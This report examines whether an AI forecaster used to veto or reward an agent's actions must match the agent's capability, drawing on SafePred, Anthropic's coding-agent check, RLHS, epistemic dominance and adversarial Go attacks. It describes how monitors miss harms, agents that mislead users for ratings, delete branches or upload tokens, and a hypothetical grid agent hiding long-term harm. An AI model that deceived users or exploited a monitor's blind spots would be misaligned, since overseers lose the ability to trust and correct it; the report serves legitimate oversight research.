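# Whether a forecaster of consequences must be as capable as the AI it judges

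## The forecaster, the agent and the question

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating machinery. Somebody has to decide which of these actions may go ahead. Often the simplest method is to let the agent act and then look at the result. If it rewrites a paragraph badly, the user can restore the old version. For actions that can't safely be tried first, some researchers and companies use a second AI system that reads the proposed action and predicts its consequences before the agent carries it out. In this report, the second system is the forecaster, and the overseer is whoever uses its forecast to decide whether the action goes ahead, whether a person, an AI or both.

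The forecaster may well be less capable than the AI it judges. Its makers may keep it small so that it can check every action with little compute, or they may prefer an older model whose behaviour they know. Whether it can still do its job depends a good deal on what that job is.

In a hypothetical example, an AI manages a regional electricity grid. Each month it proposes 1,000 actions, such as opening and closing lines, buying reserve power, scheduling maintenance, and changing the settings of protective equipment. Ten of them would do serious harm, and nobody knows in advance which ten.

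### Results that nobody can wait for

Some harm appears too late to guide the choices that cause it. If the grid agent runs a transformer hot every summer evening to save money, the insulation ages a little faster, and the transformer fails years later, after thousands of similar choices. Some harm is permanent. Restoring power after a blackout does not bring back what the blackout destroyed. And some bad choices never show. If an agent buys too little reserve power, the shortage causes no harm in months when no large power station fails, so a long run of quiet months tells us little about the risk the agent was taking.

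Agents that operate computers already produce cases like these. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades a machine's main Python installation to get one project running. The project then runs, but package managers and services that relied on the old version break, and repair may mean reinstalling the system. In another example, an agent clears out log files, leaving nothing for a later audit to examine. A check that looks only at the current screen and action would probably pass both. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the safety check on its coding agent, describes plainer cases from an incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

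In SafePred, the forecaster is a language model that predicts the result of a candidate action before it runs. It receives the state of the screen, the candidate action, the user's task, the last few steps, the current plan and a list of safety rules. It predicts both the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. The action may run if its score is at or below a threshold. If no candidate passes, the agent gets the forecast back as guidance and tries again.

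Chen and colleagues also trained a small forecaster, with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,500 predictions written by larger models. They report safety results comparable to those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a small forecaster, but it compares one forecaster with another and doesn't show how well either would judge an agent much more capable than itself.

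### Veto and reward

An overseer can use a forecast in two ways. One is as a veto, where the forecaster blocks an action if its predicted harm exceeds a threshold. SafePred works this way. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to predict rather than act, would do the same when used as a guardrail.

A forecaster's effect on safety can depend on whether it can block an agent's actions or only advise. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran the same agents with no forecasts, with optional forecasts they could ignore, and with forecasts that could block their actions. On simulated office work, an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B was scored out of 100 for keeping within its permissions. It scored 76.8 with no forecasts, 73.4 with optional forecasts and 85.1 with a veto. Agents that asked for advice nearly always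 changed their next action, but seldom replaced an unsafe action with a safe one. In simulated household tasks, the veto raised the rate of confirmed safe success from about 20% to 33% for one model but lowered it from 28% to 21% for another.

In these runs, the forecaster and the agent used the same underlying model by default, so they were equally capable, at least in that crude sense. Many violations remained even with the forecaster. Equal capability therefore does not guarantee success, whether or not success requires it.

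The other use of a forecast is as a reward. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the result is years away, the score has to come from somebody's expectation of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses such expectations. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Training proceeds one step at a time and bases the agent's reward on that estimate, never on what actually followed.

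When a forecaster only vetoes actions, the agent it judges already exists, and mistaken forecasts don't change that agent. When forecasts are used as rewards in training, they partly shape the agent, so if the forecaster regularly overrates some kind of action, training produces an agent that takes that kind of action more often.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this in shopping assistants in *RLHS*. A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the full list of features, but the customer could not. The customer chose a product and rated the assistant before finding out whether the purchase was any good, so the rating was in effect a forecast. As training went on, ratings rose while the customer's real benefit fell, eventually below zero, the value given to buying nothing. One assistant claimed that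 two televisions had 8K resolution when none on offer did. Liang and colleagues then showed the customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating. This outcome was also a forecast, but the assistant's claims could not influence it, and ratings and real benefit rose together.

The model that played the customer and judged the assistant had 70 billion parameters, while the assistant had 7 billion. Training still taught the assistant to mislead the customer, because the assistant had product information that the customer lacked.

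Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings. In lectures summarised in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. A forecaster that only vetoes proposals is not exposed to this problem in the same way as one that supplies the scores. This distinction blurs if a blocked agent may revise and resubmit its proposal, since even an untrained agent can then keep trying until something passes.

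### Two ways to be wrong

In the grid example, a forecaster with a veto might catch 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly reject 5% of the rest. It would stop nine of the ten harmful actions and let one through, which is a false approval. It would also block about 50 of the 990 harmless actions, which are false rejections.

Although the forecaster catches 90% of harmful actions, only nine of the roughly 59 actions it blocks each month are harmful. An engineer who reviews the blocked actions will find that about five out of six were fine, and may start approving them without checking carefully.

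Overall accuracy doesn't help us judge such a forecaster. This one is right about 95% of the time. A forecaster that approved everything would stop no harmful actions, yet it would be right 99% of the time, because 990 of the 1,000 actions are harmless. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in real forecasters. Models with good overall accuracy missed many of the risky actions, and several missed more of them when asked about later steps than about the current one.

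A forecaster that rejected every action would let no harmful one through, and it would need no ability. (On a real grid somebody must keep supply and demand in balance, so "reject" has to mean that human operators carry on as before. Without a safe default, blocking an action can itself do harm.) Zhao and colleagues unintentionally built something close to this forecaster when they swapped warnings and all-clears to test whether agents made real use of the forecasts. The safety score rose from 85.1 with the original forecasts to 90.1 with the reversed ones, while the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Presumably most proposals were harmless and the reversed forecaster blocked them, which left the agent little chance to do anything, harmful or otherwise.

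The overseer can move the threshold between these two extremes. Anthropic publishes error rates for a veto in daily use, the two-stage check on its coding agent. The first stage is a quick filter told to err on the side of blocking, and the second is a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage added, the check wrongly blocks only 0.4% but misses 17%. The miss rates rest on only 52 real cases, and the check is only partly a forecaster, because its decisions depend on whether the user authorised an action as well as on what the action would do. Applying its rates to the grid's 1,000 actions still shows the trade-off between wrongful blocks and misses.

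| Forecaster | Harmful actions let through, of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Anthropic's full check | 1.7 | 4 |
| The grid example | 1 | about 50 |
| Anthropic's strict filter alone | 0.7 | 84 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 990 |

The best row depends on how much loss each kind of error causes. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions the forecaster misses and *f* the share of harmless ones it blocks. If a false approval causes a loss of *A* and a false rejection a loss of *R*, the monthly loss from errors is 10*mA* + 990*fR*. With the two sets of rates, the strict filter causes less loss than the full check whenever *A* is more than about 77 times *R*. That condition seems easy to meet when a false approval causes a blackout and a false rejection postpones a line inspection. It may not be easy to meet for most software work, and Anthropic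 chose the lenient setting.

A false rejection need not stop the agent from finishing its task. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Fifty blocked actions on the grid might therefore mean fifty delays, which is tolerable for maintenance but much less so for a switching decision that has to happen within a minute.

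A more capable forecaster lets the overseer miss fewer harmful actions for the same number of wrongful blocks. With a weaker one, the overseer has to accept more false approvals, more wrongful blocks, or some of both. Even a weaker forecaster can keep the agent safe if the overseer refuses enough actions, so it is more useful to ask both how much harm gets through and how much of the agent's good work survives.

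Not all errors come from a lack of foresight. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a study of human reviewers, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, against 89% for the automated check. Testers who had already clicked through 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. The study comes from the company that sells the product, and the testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own code. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that they missed the command through inattention rather than a lack of understanding.

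### What lost usefulness amounts to

Christiano described the drawback of using forecasts as rewards years before these experiments, in writing on reward engineering, the problem of choosing rewards so that an agent that earns them behaves well. Nobody can train an agent by waiting forty years to see how each decision turned out. Christiano saw only one real way round this, which is to reward the agent according to the long-term effects the overseer expects. The agent's competence is then, in some sense, limited by the overseer's, because an action whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee earns no reward and the agent has no reason to learn it.

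The limit is tighter or looser depending on what the overseer may use. Christiano allows it to observe an action's short-term effects before scoring. Farquhar and colleagues rule out real outcomes but would let it put great effort into a forecast, even using prediction markets and whole research projects. They accept that this still limits what their agents can learn. The agents should not learn harmful strategies that the overseer cannot understand, but they will also miss excellent ones. As an example, they cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so no human overseer would have rewarded it in advance.

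Suppose the grid agent finds an odd switching pattern that cuts line losses by a few percent, for reasons spread across years of operating data. If the forecaster cannot see why the pattern works, a cautious overseer will reject it. Christiano discussed this kind of case in a later comment. He said that if a model trained on historical data could predict that an action will turn out well, and the overseer cannot, the developer gives up competitiveness, so the agent will do worse than rivals built without such a restriction. Another participant had suggested that the overseer could give lower ratings to actions it didn't understand and become more capable later with the help of AI. Christiano doubted that this would let the overseer catch up. By the time it can understand today's puzzling action, the agent may be proposing even harder ones.

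The argument bears on safety as well as commerce, because people can switch a veto off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Those users were avoiding prompts to approve each action, not a forecaster's false rejections. But a grid company that loses fifty good actions a month to its forecaster, while a neighbouring company loses none, would be similarly tempted to switch the forecaster off.

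## What "as capable as" can mean

A grid company that wanted fewer false rejections could buy a more capable forecaster, but it would first have to decide which kind of capability it needed. A forecaster can be more capable than the agent in one respect and less capable in another, so a "capability gap" between them means little unless the measure is specified.

| Measure | The forecaster is as capable as the agent if |
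|---|---|
| General skill | it has as much computing power, or does as well across a broad range of tasks |
| Average accuracy | its predictions about the proposed actions are right as often as the agent's |
| Knowledge | it knows whatever the agent knows about this particular action |
| Worst-case accuracy | its prediction is as good as the agent's even on the action, among all those the agent could find, whose harm it most underestimates |

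"As capable as" can mean equal in size, in skill at a task, or in knowledge, and two cases from the previous section show that these can differ. Chen and colleagues' small forecaster roughly matched a far larger model on safety. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant misled a simulated customer, played by a model ten times its size, because the assistant knew more about the products.

### What a stronger overseer can miss

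Christiano illustrates missing knowledge with a painting. Someone asks an AI for an original work, and an overseer who judges art better than the AI does scores the result. If the AI copied an obscure picture from its training data, the overseer may not be able to tell from the painting alone, because the AI only had to remember one picture and the overseer would have to search every picture there is. If the AI looks up images in a database as it works, the overseer can check which ones it opened. If the picture is stored in the AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the overseer needs a way to extract it from them.

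Taylor et al. (2016) make the same point with the example of a plagiarised novel. A weak system could copy a book and disguise it with a simple rewrite that defeats a text search. Anyone with both books would notice the copying, but the reader has only one. Taylor et al. conclude that a smarter system probably can't reliably assess a simpler one in general, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem.

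A weak agent can acquire such knowledge through ordinary training. Training adjusts its weights over many examples until its actions succeed, and this can teach it regularities that nobody has written down. Even if the overseer studies the same examples, it may not learn the same regularities.

Number theory offers a cleaner example. Fermat's test for whether a large number *n* is prime picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *a* to the power *n* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails. But 1,729, which equals 7 × 13 × 19, passes for every choice of *a*. Multiplying 6*k* + 1, 12*k* + 1 and 18*k* + 1 gives a number with the same property whenever all three are prime. An agent that makes a number this way knows it isn't prime, because it knows the factors. An overseer that relies on Fermat's test will accept the number,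 however many times it repeats the test.

The test appears in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC uses it for a related problem, telling apart two different reasons why something passes a check. Better tests for primes catch these numbers easily, so here the overseer can gain the knowledge it lacks.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a version of the problem with no known solution. It uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. The function is quick to compute, but nobody has published a practical way to reverse it. Suppose the agent must produce an output whose input began with 111. It picks such an input and computes the output. The overseer sees only the 256 bits and has no known practical way to tell from them whether the input began with 111,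 even if it is more capable than the agent.

In this task the agent can at least prove that its answer is good by revealing its input. Suppose instead that the agent must hand over a string that does not come from such an input. An honest agent draws the bits at random, and then has nothing to reveal that would prove it did so. A commenter on Arbital points out that the first task allows a short proof that an answer is good, while the second allows only a short proof that an answer is bad. Showing that a proposed action hides no trap seems closer to the second task. An agent that rewrites the settings of a protective relay can explain what each setting is for, but no short explanation shows that the settings have no harmful effect in any rare combination of conditions.

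The overseer doesn't have to be right about everything. Christiano and Arbital both describe a lower standard, which we can call adequate oversight, in which the overseer's score should be right *as far as the agent can tell*. If the overseer scores two paintings equally, but the agent can predict which one the overseer would prefer on learning the whole truth, oversight is inadequate, because training on those scores gives the agent no reason to produce the better painting. The agent may even learn to copy existing paintings if that is easier than making original ones. If the agent can't predict the preference, the overseer may still be wrong about both paintings, but the agent can't deliberately exploit the errors.

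### Epistemic dominance

Christiano later tried to say exactly what it would take for an overseer to know whatever another system knows. The obvious definition, that the overseer always makes the more accurate prediction, asks too much. Learning a true fact improves our predictions as a whole, but it will almost certainly push some of them the wrong way. His definition asks instead whose forecast we would go by if we could see both:

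E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

Here X is any quantity with fixed bounds, such as the hours of blackout an action will cause in the next year. E1[X] is the forecaster's estimate of X, and E2 stands for the agent's estimates. The plain E stands for the expectations of whoever is deciding whether to trust the forecaster, say the grid's chief engineer. Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the two sets of estimates, for example that the forecaster's figure is about two hours and the agent's about nine. The condition is that whatever the engineer learns about the two sets of estimates, she still expects the forecaster's estimate of X to be right on average. If this holds for every X and every Φ, the forecaster epistemically dominates the agent. The engineer then believes that the forecaster's estimates already include all the useful information in the agent's.

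Suppose an action is dangerous only when the day is hot and a certain relay is worn. Half the days are hot and half the relays are worn, independently of each other. When both conditions hold, the action has an 80% chance of causing a ten-hour blackout, so the expected blackout is eight hours. Otherwise it is zero. The agent has inspected the relay but doesn't know the weather. One forecaster knows the weather but not the state of the relay, and another knows both.

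| Day and relay | Expected blackout | Agent's estimate | Forecaster that knows only the weather | Forecaster that knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, worn | 8 hours | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hot, sound | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cool, worn | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool, sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a hot day with a worn relay, the agent and the weather-only forecaster both estimate four hours. An engineer who hears both estimates should expect eight, because the agent's shows that the relay is worn and the forecaster's shows that the day is hot. The left side of the formula is 8 and the right side is 4, so this forecaster doesn't dominate the agent, even though the two are equally accurate on average. The forecaster that knows both facts does dominate the agent, because in every row an engineer who hears its estimate can ignore the agent's.

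It will still be wrong sometimes. On one in five hot days with a worn relay, no blackout follows, and the agent's estimate of four hours is closer to the truth than eight. The agent is lucky on those days, because it can't tell in advance that there will be no blackout.

We can also write the formula as E[X − E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)] = 0. The forecaster's error averages zero whatever we learn about the agent's estimates, so those estimates don't help us predict its errors. This is why dominance would make oversight adequate. Christiano gives the example of an agent proposing a computer design with a hidden back door for attackers. If the agent has good reason to think the back door will work, an overseer that dominates the agent knows about it too.

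An agent may also know things it never states. Christiano therefore counts as its beliefs whatever one could reasonably ascribe to it from how it works and what it does. For example, if a chess program heads for a certain position and we assume it is trying to win, we can ascribe to it the belief that the position is good for its side. The overseer's beliefs are its answers to questions, and they have to dominate every set of beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to the agent. Christiano does not formally define "reasonably". One critic replied that behaviour alone never determines what a system believes, so the interpreter supplies part of the answer.

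No fixed overseer could dominate every agent, since somebody can always build an agent with more elaborate beliefs. Christiano therefore gives each computation C its own overseer A[C], which grows more powerful as C does. The family of overseers is *ascription universal* if every A[C] dominates its C. He is mostly interested in an A[C] that is only slightly more powerful than C, by analogy with a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown.

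The limit matters because an overseer vastly more powerful than the agent would have little practical use. A developer could spend the same money on a far more capable agent instead, and a rival might do so. Christiano has said that an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent is acceptable if it scores fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. This could work in training, where the overseer can score a sample, but not for a forecaster with a veto, which has to read every action.

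A forecaster with a veto can be weaker than its agent overall, because it only needs to dominate the agent on the harm of the action it is judging, whereas universality covers everything the agent has beliefs about. Sometimes this takes very little skill. For example, a working thermometer inside a transformer dominates a brilliant engineer in another city on how hot the transformer is.

Even full universality does not require the overseer to understand the agent completely. The overseer has to know the facts that the agent knows, and a simple statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to past demand, probably contains no facts that its users lack. If an agent reaches its conclusions by deduction, the overseer can check that its premises fit past data and then follow the reasoning. Opaque methods, which work for reasons nobody can state, are harder to oversee, and Christiano was more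 worried about them. The overseer can see that such a method has predicted well, but it must still discover what else the method implies about the world. One proposed way to do this is to train the overseer jointly with the agent.

Dominance also depends on who is judging. An engineer who knows no chemistry may trust a forecaster that misses a chemical hazard any chemist would notice. When a commenter raised this problem, Christiano replied that an AI that looks safe to somebody without much chemistry will probably be safe. He conceded that it might still cause a disaster that a chemist could have predicted. A guarantee about one agent doesn't extend to a process that tries many agents and keeps whichever gets past the overseer. For that case, Christiano would require the overseer to dominate the whole process, including the selection.

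### Who should decide when each side knows something

Game theorists have reached a related result about who should make the final decision. In an off-switch game, an AI assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to permit or stop the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, the person and the assistant each have information that the other lacks.

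In one of their examples, the assistant has written code to delete some files. It knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the person knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Matching code gains 3 points on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, while new code on the old version crashes the computer and loses 5.

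If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and stop it on the old one, which gives an average gain of 1. The average gain rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. Old code can do little damage, and the person can now infer from the assistant's question that the code is new.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone with no loss on average, even if neither side knows the whole situation. The same is true if one side can pass on everything it has observed. A forecaster could therefore make the final decision without knowing all the facts, as long as it knew every relevant fact the agent knew. Giving one side only some of the information it lacks has less predictable effects. In a version of the file example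 with three operating systems, telling the person exactly which one is running raises the average gain from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks permission less often.

The proofs assume that the two sides share a goal, that asking has no downside, that the person is perfectly rational and that there is only one decision to make. They depend heavily on the shared goal, which makes it safe to let a better-informed assistant act without asking and gives the assistant a reason to report honestly. We can't count on that safety or honesty with a grid agent that might have aims of its own. A forecaster that already knows what the agent knows depends less on the agent's goodwill, because the agent can tell it nothing new about the action, at least while the agent can't bypass the veto.

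### Right on average and right every time

Developers usually test general skill and average accuracy, which are the easiest of the four to measure. A high average can hide a lot of unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

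The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of them got at least one answer right in every family, so they did not lack the ability.

A single mistake can greatly lower the result of this calculation. Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one mistake, on the fourth question. It has been right 23 times out of 24, or about 96% of the time. But if we draw four of its six answers to the fourth question at random, the chance that all four are right is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or one in three.

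The models did better than we would expect from their single-try scores. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer correctly sixteen times in a row only about 61% of the time. The top five managed 85.8%, so their mistakes must cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

If a forecaster's errors were random, an agent allowed to resubmit blocked proposals could eventually get almost any harmful action through. A forecaster whose errors are bunched stops most harmful actions every time, but it repeatedly lets through the kinds whose harm it underestimates.

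These scores still don't measure worst-case accuracy. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had answered wrongly, but they didn't search for the questions that each of the 18 models would find hardest. An agent that did search might find some that its forecaster always gets wrong. An individual human reviewer isn't a perfect standard either. People working alone, with only pen and paper or a scratchpad, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

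### Go programs that lose to weaker players

In the board game Go, researchers have searched for the worst case directly. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo chooses its moves by estimating who will win from the positions they lead to, so it works partly as a forecaster. When set to play at superhuman strength, it lost more than 97% of its games against the adversary.

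The adversary doesn't play Go well. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it can't be saved. The project's page on *Human games* includes a game in which Tony Wang, the first author and a novice at Go, convincingly beat the adversary. A novice can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, while KataGo can beat top professionals, so no single scale of skill can rank all three.

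Two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's weakness. The adversary beat them far less often, but Wang argued that even a 3.5% win rate reveals a flaw. A player who won that often against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world, yet this adversary loses to a weak amateur. Human experts also learned the trick, and one of Wang's co-authors used it to beat Leela Zero without help from a computer.

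More computing power did not remove the problem. Go programs look ahead by examining possible future positions, and each examination is called a visit. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary, using 600 visits, won 72% of games against KataGo using 10 million. Looking further ahead helped KataGo less than one might expect because it applied the same mistaken judgement to the positions it reached.

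KataGo's developers then trained it against attacks of this kind, and the attacking team retrained its adversary against the December 2023 version. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the new adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits and 27% when it used 65,536. The added training and the extra search evidently helped, but a superhuman program should hardly ever lose to such an opponent.

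All the vulnerable programs shared one type of neural network, which might have caused the weakness, so the team also built a Go program on a different type, a vision transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes this program as just short of superhuman, but the original attack still worked on it. The team put another program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and it then lost to a new variation on the ring.

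Greater skill, then, does not guarantee worst-case accuracy, even in a game with fixed rules and a board that both players can see. The adversary had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against KataGo itself, an advantage that a new agent might lack. A later section covers how such selection affects a forecaster. *Adversarial policies in Go* also reports that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. The defenses failed against opponents that could train again afterwards. How much an agent has practised against its forecaster may therefore matter more than how strong the agent is.

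## The argument that the forecaster must see as far as the agent

KataGo and its adversary at least shared a board that both could see in full. An agent that runs a power grid acts in a much larger world, and it may foresee effects of its actions that the forecaster doesn't. Some researchers conclude that nobody can rely on a forecaster less capable than the agent. Their argument has four premises:

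1. The agent foresees some effects of its actions that the forecaster does not.
2. Some harmful plans look harmless to anyone who doesn't foresee those effects.
3. The agent's choices will sooner or later reach such plans.
4. The forecaster can't catch these plans, and it can't tell that it is missing anything.

If all four hold, a weaker forecaster will approve some harmful actions, and moving the threshold won't prevent this unless the overseer rejects nearly everything.

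Suppose that in March the grid agent proposes postponing maintenance on three transformers until October. The agent foresees that by August a line closure elsewhere will leave these three as a city's only supply during the hottest weeks of the year. A forecaster that sees only one month ahead predicts lower overtime costs and no harm. Nothing about the proposal looks unusual, so the forecaster has no reason to refer it to an engineer.

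The argument covers only harm that the agent foresees and the forecaster doesn't. If the agent didn't know about the line closure, the city might still lose power, but an equally capable forecaster would have missed the danger too. And an agent that foresaw the blackout and wanted to prevent it would not propose the delay. The third premise therefore depends on the agent having some reason to choose such a plan, such as aims that differ from the company's.

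### Checking the work of a superior system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that an AI smarter than us in some domain examines options we never consider, so we can't check them all in our heads. The consequences of its output also depend on the real world, which we only partly know. And a plan that achieves something we can't already achieve must, he argues, rely on a fact we don't know, even if that fact is only that these actions lead to the result we want. We therefore can't work out what else the actions will do.

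Yudkowsky infers that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. He adds that people could not guarantee such understanding even with an untrustworthy human who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them. If he is right, a forecaster must be much more capable than the agent, not just equally capable.

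But a forecaster with a veto only has to judge the harm, and sometimes a rough upper limit on it is enough. An engineer can't list everything that will follow from opening a line, but she may know that the line carries no load and that somebody can close it again within a minute. Yudkowsky was also writing about an extreme case, a single action large enough to protect the world from every other dangerous AI. Such an action would presumably depend on much that we don't know, which is probably not true of a new inspection schedule.

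His standard example is the air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* describes asking somebody from the tenth century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They could suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect the machine to cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies that we wouldn't expect to work even after seeing them in full, unless we first learned the background facts.

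The example shows a missed benefit: a tenth-century forecaster would see no point in the machine and might well wrongly reject it. The argument depends on missed harms, and there is one in the air conditioner's history. For decades manufacturers filled cooling equipment with chlorofluorocarbons, which they valued because these gases don't burn or poison people. In 1974 two chemists worked out that the gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A tenth-century reader could not have learned this from the blueprint, but the engineers who designed the machines hadn't foreseen it either. A forecaster that matched the agent's abilities would also miss a harm of this kind.

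How much an agent can know that we don't depends on the domain. A person who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can always draw, so no amount of intelligence would let an agent beat them. *Strong uncontainability* adds that we know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence it. On the grid, we might trust a modest forecaster to predict how current divides between two lines, but trust it much less to predict how traders and tired control-room staff will respond to a new pricing rule.

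The first premise can hold even when the agent is weaker than its forecaster, as it did when a weaker program beat KataGo. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests this can happen when an AI searches among options that people find hard to explore.

### Predicting the choice and predicting its effects

A related argument is about predicting an agent's actions, rather than their consequences. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a superhuman character, his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Yudkowsky generalized from this, arguing that if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So you can't predict its moves exactly unless you are as good at chess as it is.

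A forecaster with a veto has to predict what will happen if the agent's proposed action goes ahead. It doesn't have to predict which action the agent will choose, because the agent has already chosen. Vinge's principle doesn't rule out forecasting the consequences of a known action. For example, many people who could never find Deep Blue's best move can see that a certain move loses the queen.

The outcome can even be easier to predict than the choice. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. At every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely makes you expect to win sooner if RandomBlue plays it,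 because it is probably a blunder, but to lose sooner if Deep Blue plays it, because it is probably better than you realized.

We can be this confident about Deep Blue because we know it is trying to win. An overseer who doesn't know what a grid agent is trying to do can conclude much less from a puzzling proposal. The proposal probably serves the agent's aims, but that is reassuring only if those aims are good.

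Predicting an action's effects also becomes hard to separate from predicting the agent's choices when the action gives the agent more to decide. Suppose the agent proposes to take over buying reserve power for a year. The effects of approval depend mostly on what the agent then buys, so the forecaster has to predict those choices.

An obvious way to predict those choices is to study the agent's record. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much we can learn from such a record. In one of their examples, an AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each works for ordinary patients, and the observer has all the same results. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that the AI might be using.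 The chances of a good outcome under each model are as follows.

| Patients and model | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but an AI that used the first model would choose the second treatment for the new patients, and an AI that used the second model would choose the first treatment. The observer therefore can't tell from the record which treatment the AI will choose. In other cases the observer can rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact test for when this is possible. Roughly, it helps if the new conditions were already common among the old cases.

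A doctor who already has the AI's prescription needs to know which model is true of her patients, not which one the AI is using. She can't determine this from the results of ordinary patients, and neither can the AI. The AI may act on one of the models with complete confidence, but it has no more evidence for that model than she has, so a forecaster that matched the AI in every respect would also be guessing.

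### A supervisor that sees one day ahead

In December 2022 Christiano debated the four-premise argument in writing with Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano had described a simple way to train a planning AI safely. The developer samples some of its decisions, and people judge them with the help of a supervisor AI that explains what each decision would lead to. If the judgements are good enough, any action the planner knows people would dislike gets a low reward. Alfour asked why anyone should expect the supervisor's judgements to remain good once the planner began proposing plans unlike any it had been trained on.

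He illustrated the worry with a story. The supervisor and the humans together are good at judging the effects of plans up to one day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day, or even within a week. Then it gains the ability to plan years ahead, and it recommends a plan that will do harm over that much longer period. The supervisor and the humans see nothing wrong and approve it.

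Christiano objected to the third step, in which the planner suddenly becomes able to plan for years. Alfour had asked how the supervisor could get better at judging long plans without carrying any out, and Christiano asked how the planner could get better at making them under the same condition. Whatever the answer, he said, he would try to show that the supervisor could improve in the same way. For example, the planner might reason deductively from what it already knew, learn a procedure for looking a few steps ahead that also worked for many steps, or make better predictions and plan with them. A supervisor could do all of these things to work out what a plan would lead to.

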